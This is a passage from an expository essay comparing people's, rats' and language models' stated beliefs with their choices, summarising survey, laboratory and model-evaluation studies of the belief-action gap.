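Wolff and Folli list seven earlier studies, with rates from 52 to 89 per cent. The highest comes from games with two options, in which guessing would give 50 per cent. Wolff and Folli suggest the rates are low because people's beliefs are unstable. Someone who bets a colleague that her football team will win may put its chances at 60 per cent during the conversation. On the way home she remembers that a top scorer is injured and puts them at 33 per cent, although she knew about the injury all along. In their model, a person has a range of possible credences and draws one at random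 whenever she needs one.

Someone whose credences vary randomly from moment to moment can look inconsistent even if she always acts on what she believes at the time. Suppose 70 per cent of the credences she might draw favour the left of two options. If she draws one credence when she acts and another, independently, when she reports her belief, the two will favour the same option only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time.

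In their main experiment, 55 people each played 24 rounds in which they chose one of four labelled boxes. They won €7 if they avoided the box that a random participant in an earlier experiment had chosen. This setup leaves little doubt about the participants' values. With only one prize, even someone cautious in Buchak's sense should choose the box with the best chance of winning, and there was no live opponent whose earnings they might have cared about. People made the best response to their stated beliefs about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

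Wolff and Folli expected the rate to rise when they showed people more of the earlier choices, but it did not, even when they showed as many as 360. Their model can explain this, because information that contradicts a hunch can make a person less certain. They devised the model after seeing this result, though, so a later experiment is a better test of it. In it, they asked people for the same probabilities twice, seven seconds apart, with no new information. People often changed their answers, and the model predicted when they would.

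So some of the apparent gap between belief and action comes from poor measurement, but a better questionnaire would not remove it, because these people had no single stable credence to report. In Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's games, people's choices showed shallower thinking than their stated beliefs. Random draws do not explain this, since they should make a choice look too deep as often as too shallow. People in those games probably did fail to use something when they chose that they could work out when asked.

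### Investors' expectations and portfolios

People might take more care over their savings than over a laboratory game. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019) compared the return that clients of the investment firm Vanguard expected from the stock market over the next year with the share of each client's portfolio in stocks. Clients stated their expectations in a survey, and the researchers looked up their holdings. The revised version of the paper covers 46,419 survey responses from February 2017 to June 2020. Respondents had an average of $520,000 at the firm.

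Respondents who expected a return one percentage point higher had only 0.69 percentage points more of their portfolio in stocks. The researchers compared this with a standard model that the economist Robert Merton published in 1969, in which

share in stocks = (expected return − return on safe assets) ÷ (γ × variance of returns).

Here γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk, and experiments usually find values between 3 and 10. The standard deviation of yearly stock returns is about 20 per cent, so their variance is 0.2² = 0.04. If γ is 4, each extra percentage point of expected return should add 1 ÷ (4 × 0.04) = 6.25 points to the share in stocks, about nine times as much as in the data.

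The weak response cannot be explained by investors disliking risk more than experiments suggest. A γ of 36 would match the response, but even with a γ of 30, the model's investor would typically have 5 per cent of her portfolio in stocks, whereas the respondents had 67.5 per cent.

Poor measurement explains part of the difference. If someone's answer is too high by accident, she won't own extra stocks to match it, so random errors make portfolios look less responsive to beliefs than they are. The survey also asked how likely various ranges of return were, which provided a second estimate of each person's expectation, but the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.49. When Giglio and colleagues used each estimate to correct for errors in the other, the estimated response rose from 0.69 to 1.18 points. The correction would be too small if the same errors affected both answers. However, the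 portfolios of people who spent longer on the survey were no more responsive to their beliefs, which suggests that carelessness was not the main problem.

Obstacles between belief and action seem to explain much of the rest. The response was 0.74 among people who rarely traded and 1.76 among those who traded most. It was 0.81 among people with little confidence in their forecasts and 1.45 among those who were extremely confident. The investors who best fitted Merton's assumptions traded a lot, logged in at least seven times a month, were extremely confident, and had accounts in which they could sell stocks without paying tax on the gains. Their response was 3.55, not far from the 4.2 that the model predicts for a γ of 6. The estimate of 3.55 is imprecise, however, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 6.

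Changes in investors' expectations helped predict whether those who traded bought or sold stocks, and how much. These changes did not predict when investors would trade, so an observer who knew only an investor's beliefs and values would often expect trades that the investor did not make. The observer could predict trades more accurately by also knowing how often the investor looked at the account.

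Taxes and inattention are probably only part of the explanation. In an experiment in *Insensitive Investors* (Charles, Frydman and Kilic, 2024), people's valuations of assets also responded far too little to their own expectations. The paper suggests that people cannot calculate precisely what an asset is worth to them. *On the Decision-Relevance of Subjective Beliefs* (Yang, 2023) considers the related possibility that people are unsure how a belief should affect what they do. For example, a driver may be confident that the chance of a jam is 35 per cent without knowing whether that is high enough to make the back road better.

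In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) questions the measurements instead. People's reported beliefs depend partly on an uninformative default that the question's design suggests, even when they have an incentive to answer truthfully. This is a good reason to distrust the exact numbers, but it doesn't necessarily explain why investors respond so weakly to their beliefs. If everyone's answer moved halfway towards the same default, the answers would differ half as much as the real beliefs, and portfolios would look twice as responsive as they are. The default could make portfolios look less responsive only if it influenced some people's answers much more than others'.

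Stated beliefs can predict simpler choices. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people decided in 7,200 trials whether to accept the output of a simulated AI system or act on their own. The tasks were checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. People's stated beliefs about the system's accuracy were the main influence on whether they accepted its output. They updated these beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. This is compatible with the modelling reading, which describes the beliefs people have, even if they should have different ones.

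### Rats and devalued rewards

Animals cannot state their beliefs, but researchers can change what an animal wants and see whether its behaviour changes immediately. Solway and Botvinick describe several such experiments in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*. In one, a rat learns that pulling a chain brings one food and pressing a lever brings another. The experimenter then *devalues* one of the foods, either by letting the rat eat its fill of it or by making the rat ill after it eats some. In the final test, the rat can use the chain and lever again, usually without receiving food, so that it cannot learn from new experience what each now leads to.

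If the rat combines what it believes about the lever with how it now values the food, it should press less from the start of the test. Rats do this under suitable conditions, and they can also do it with a sequence of acts. In an experiment published in 2009, rats received sucrose for pressing the right lever and then the left, and polycose, another carbohydrate, for pressing them in the opposite order. After eating their fill of one, they tended to choose the sequence that led to the other.

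Researchers can also change what a rat believes. If food starts to arrive whether or not the rat presses the lever, the rat presses less. In a 1929 experiment, rats ran through a maze with no food in it for several sessions. After they found food in the exit box, they immediately began entering fewer blind alleys. They had apparently learned the layout before they had much reason to use it, which supports treating beliefs and values as separate even in rats.

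After long training, however, rats may keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Psychologists usually call this a *habit*. According to Solway and Botvinick, the habit system stores associations, shaped by past rewards, between situations and responses. A rat that sees the lever then presses it without predicting what pressing will bring.

The experimenter may have misjudged what the rat believes or wants. The rat might dislike the food in one place but still want it in the training cage, which the experimenter can check by offering it the food there. It might no longer expect the lever to bring that food, but then it would have even less reason to press. A defender of the standard view could still say that the rat has come to value pressing for its own sake. That would only relabel the behavior unless the rat showed the value in some other way, such as by making an effort to reach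 a lever that never brought any food.

If the rat refuses the food and shows no other sign of wanting to press, the gap between its values and its behaviour is probably real. An observer could represent the habit as a default probability of pressing, like the default in the derivation of the softmax rule, but would have to work out that default from the rat's training, because it depends on what the rat used to want. The same rat can act on its present values after a little training and out of habit after much more, so the modelling reading may hold for an animal at one time and fail later.

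### Do a language model's reports match its decisions?

Researchers can question a language model in as many fresh conversations as they like. If they ask about its beliefs in one conversation and have it make a decision in another, the question can't affect the decision, as it might with a person. Measuring its values is harder. Experimenters can pay people and assume they want the money, but they can't safely assume this of a model.

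In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (February 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues derived tests that avoid this problem. The tests require that the model tends towards options with higher expected utility, as it would under the softmax rule or many similar rules. They allow any utilities that depend only on the diagnosis and on whether the patient has the condition. If utilities could also depend on other details of the case, one could explain any diagnosis by supposing that the model assigned a high utility to giving it to that particular patient.

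The first test checks whether a model's reported probability includes all the information about the patient that its decisions reflect. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. In a separate conversation about each patient, the model diagnoses 40 of them with the disease, and 20 of these have it. Of the other 60, 10 have it. The patients it diagnoses are more likely to have the disease than the others, although it reported the same probability for all of them, so the diagnoses must draw on information that the reported probabilities leave out.

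The second test asks whether decisions change in the right direction as the reported probability rises. If the only options were to diagnose the disease or rule it out, the model should diagnose it at least as often when it reports a higher probability. Yamin and colleagues also let the model decline to make a diagnosis, so they asked whether *any* utilities for the three options would make the pattern of choices reasonable. If q(a) is how often the model chooses option a at a given reported probability, and d(a) is how much better that option is when the patient is sick than when the patient is healthy, then

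the sum over the options of q(a) × d(a)

must not fall as the reported probability rises.

They proved that if a model passes both tests, some approximately rational agent who really held the reported beliefs would behave exactly as the model does. Passing does not prove that the model holds those beliefs, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass. If a model fails either test, no approximately rational agent who held the reported beliefs would behave as it does.

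The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5, all now more than a year old, on four kinds of medical diagnosis with 200 cases each. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, and Llama did worst on average. Adding the model's decisions to the reported probabilities reduced the error in predicting patients' true conditions by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and by 5 or 6 per cent for the others. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were borderline, and one, Llama on children with fever, failed.

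The failures show that a reported probability did not fully describe the belief behind a decision, but they do not rule out such a belief. If a model's estimate varies from one conversation to the next, as people's estimates did in the experiment with the repeated question, a decision can contain information that is missing from a single report.

### One belief behind many answers

In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder dealt with this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by treating every answer as an imperfect sign of an underlying belief. Wilder also worked on the February study. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models about 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

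For each case, the researchers used 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. One of the 13 asked for the decision plainly, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 presented four choices in three equivalent ways. For example, a model might be told to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent, that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient, or that it could take a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was sick and lost 1 point otherwise. In all three versions, anyone who maximised expected value would switch from no to yes at a probability of 20 per cent.

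Smolin and Wilder assumed that the odds of a "yes" decision depend on the odds of the underlying belief according to

odds of "yes" = (odds of the belief ÷ odds at the threshold)ᵇ,

where b is positive and measures how sharply decisions change at the threshold. Suppose a model's threshold is 20 per cent, b is 3 and its belief is 30 per cent. The odds of the belief are 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43 and the odds at the threshold are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The odds of "yes" are then about 5 to 1, so the model should decide "yes" about 83 per cent of the time.

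They estimated the thresholds and other constants from some of the cases. For each remaining case, they inferred the belief from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, or inferred it from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. They measured success by *concordance*, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which is 0.5 for random guesses. Concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. Using two underlying numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

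For the best models, the answer to a single question about probability had more than 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. The wording of the decision also affected these models less. Weaker models often required higher confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models compared in detail, showed almost no such difference. People, by contrast, tend to reverse their choice when the same outcomes are described as lives lost instead of lives saved.

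This is strong evidence that beliefs can predict a capable model's decisions. It is weaker evidence about values, because 12 of the 13 decisions came with a threshold, costs or payoffs, and the models only had to apply the values they were given. Every prompt also included an instruction to reason before answering, and a model can hardly follow an instruction to act if a probability is at least 20 per cent without estimating that probability. The prompts may therefore have produced some of the orderly behaviour measured. The plain decisions are a useful check because they came without numbers, and the stronger models still came close to switching at a definite level of belief.

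The beliefs also changed as the models reasoned. With two of the models, the researchers generated five lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. An observer therefore predicts a decision better by inferring the belief from answers that followed the same reasoning, rather than from any answers by the same model.

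### The belief-action gap

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a nine-by-nine grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step the model saw the whole map, reasoned in writing and moved one square. The researchers analysed 3,194 of these decisions, and also made the model choose a move in each situation before any reasoning.

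They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity rather than its statements, using *probes*, small classifiers they trained to identify where the model is on the map, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. They estimated its values from its moves by inverse reinforcement learning, using the softmax rule.

Let EV be the expected value of a move, given the probabilities from the probes and the estimated value of where the move would take the model from each situation. The *belief-action gap* is

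gap = the highest EV of any move − the EV of the move it made.

Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.7 that a model is on square X and 0.3 that it is on square Y. Moving right is worth 2 from X and 0 from Y, while moving up is worth 1 from either. The expected value is therefore 1.4 for moving right and 1 for moving up, so a model that moves up gives up 0.4. Knowing which square it was on would be worth a further 0.3, because it could then move right from X and up from Y, for an average of 1.7. Okcu and colleagues calculated both quantities and added them to get the model's total expected loss.

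| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the situation | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Entropy of the decoded beliefs | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning reduced the gap by more than 40 per cent, so by this measure the model's moves fitted its beliefs better. The improvement did not come from greater certainty about the model's location, because the decoded beliefs became less certain.

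There are good reasons to doubt the measure. The estimated values predicted only 29 per cent of the moves in new situations before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, while guessing among four moves would get 25 per cent right. If the values are wrong, the model may seem to act against its beliefs when it is pursuing something else. Okcu and colleagues also estimated the values separately for the moves before and after reasoning, so the gap could have shrunk partly because the second set of values described the moves better, not because the model became better at acting on its beliefs.

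The decoded beliefs are doubtful too. In situations not seen in training, the probes identified the model's exact square 35 per cent of the time before it reasoned and 13 per cent afterwards. But the map was in full view throughout, so the model had no obvious reason to become less sure of its position. By the end of its reasoning, its internal activity may have had more to do with the move it was about to make. When the researchers asked the model directly about nearby walls, it was usually right. In three cases they examined, it walked into a wall even though it could correctly report that the wall was there.

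These three cases are clearer evidence of a gap than the averages because they do not depend on the probes or the estimated values. They require only the modest assumption that the model's values did not favor walking into walls. However, the researchers asked about the walls in a separate run, and the model may not have used that information when it chose its move.

Other results show how much the written reasoning mattered. When the researchers combined a map from one decision with reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the reasoning had led to, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from that map. They also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned. The favoured move changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes coincided with a change from right to wrong, or wrong to right, in the model's answer to any of six questions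 about its current situation.

When the model changed its favourite move, it could have been updating a belief that the researchers did not ask about. Their questions covered things like walls, the key and the door, but not which move began the shortest route, which the model could learn only by working through the map. The result therefore does not show that the model changed its mind without changing its beliefs.

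### Why both results can be right

Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that beliefs predict what capable models do, while Okcu and colleagues found that the actions of a small model, gpt-oss-20b, often did not fit its beliefs. The two results are compatible, partly because the models differed. Smolin and Wilder found high concordance only for highly capable models, and they did not include gpt-oss-20b among the nine they tested. Its poor coherence fits their finding that coherence increases with capability.

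The tasks also required different kinds of thinking. In the kidney cases, it was uncertain whether the patient had the disease, but once a model had a probability for that and knew the threshold, it only had to compare the two numbers. In the grid, a model could see every relevant fact but still had to plan a route past the walls to the key, the door and the goal. If it planned badly, it could move the wrong way despite knowing exactly where it was. Its beliefs about which route was shortest might then predict its moves well, even though its beliefs about its position would predict them poorly.

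Finally, the two studies measured "belief" differently. Smolin and Wilder inferred beliefs from some of a model's answers and tested them by predicting its other answers. Okcu and colleagues read beliefs from a model's internal activity and combined them with values that predicted fewer than half of its moves. Low concordance would have been evidence that a model's answers did not reflect a common belief, but a large belief-action gap could come from faulty probes, wrong values or bad planning.

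One way to separate these explanations would be to give the same model both tasks and ask it, at each step in the grid, how likely each move is to begin a shortest route. If its answers predicted its moves, the gap would mostly reflect which beliefs the researchers had measured. If it kept making moves it had rated as unlikely to begin a shortest route, even with a clear reward for reaching the goal quickly, the gap would be much harder to explain away.
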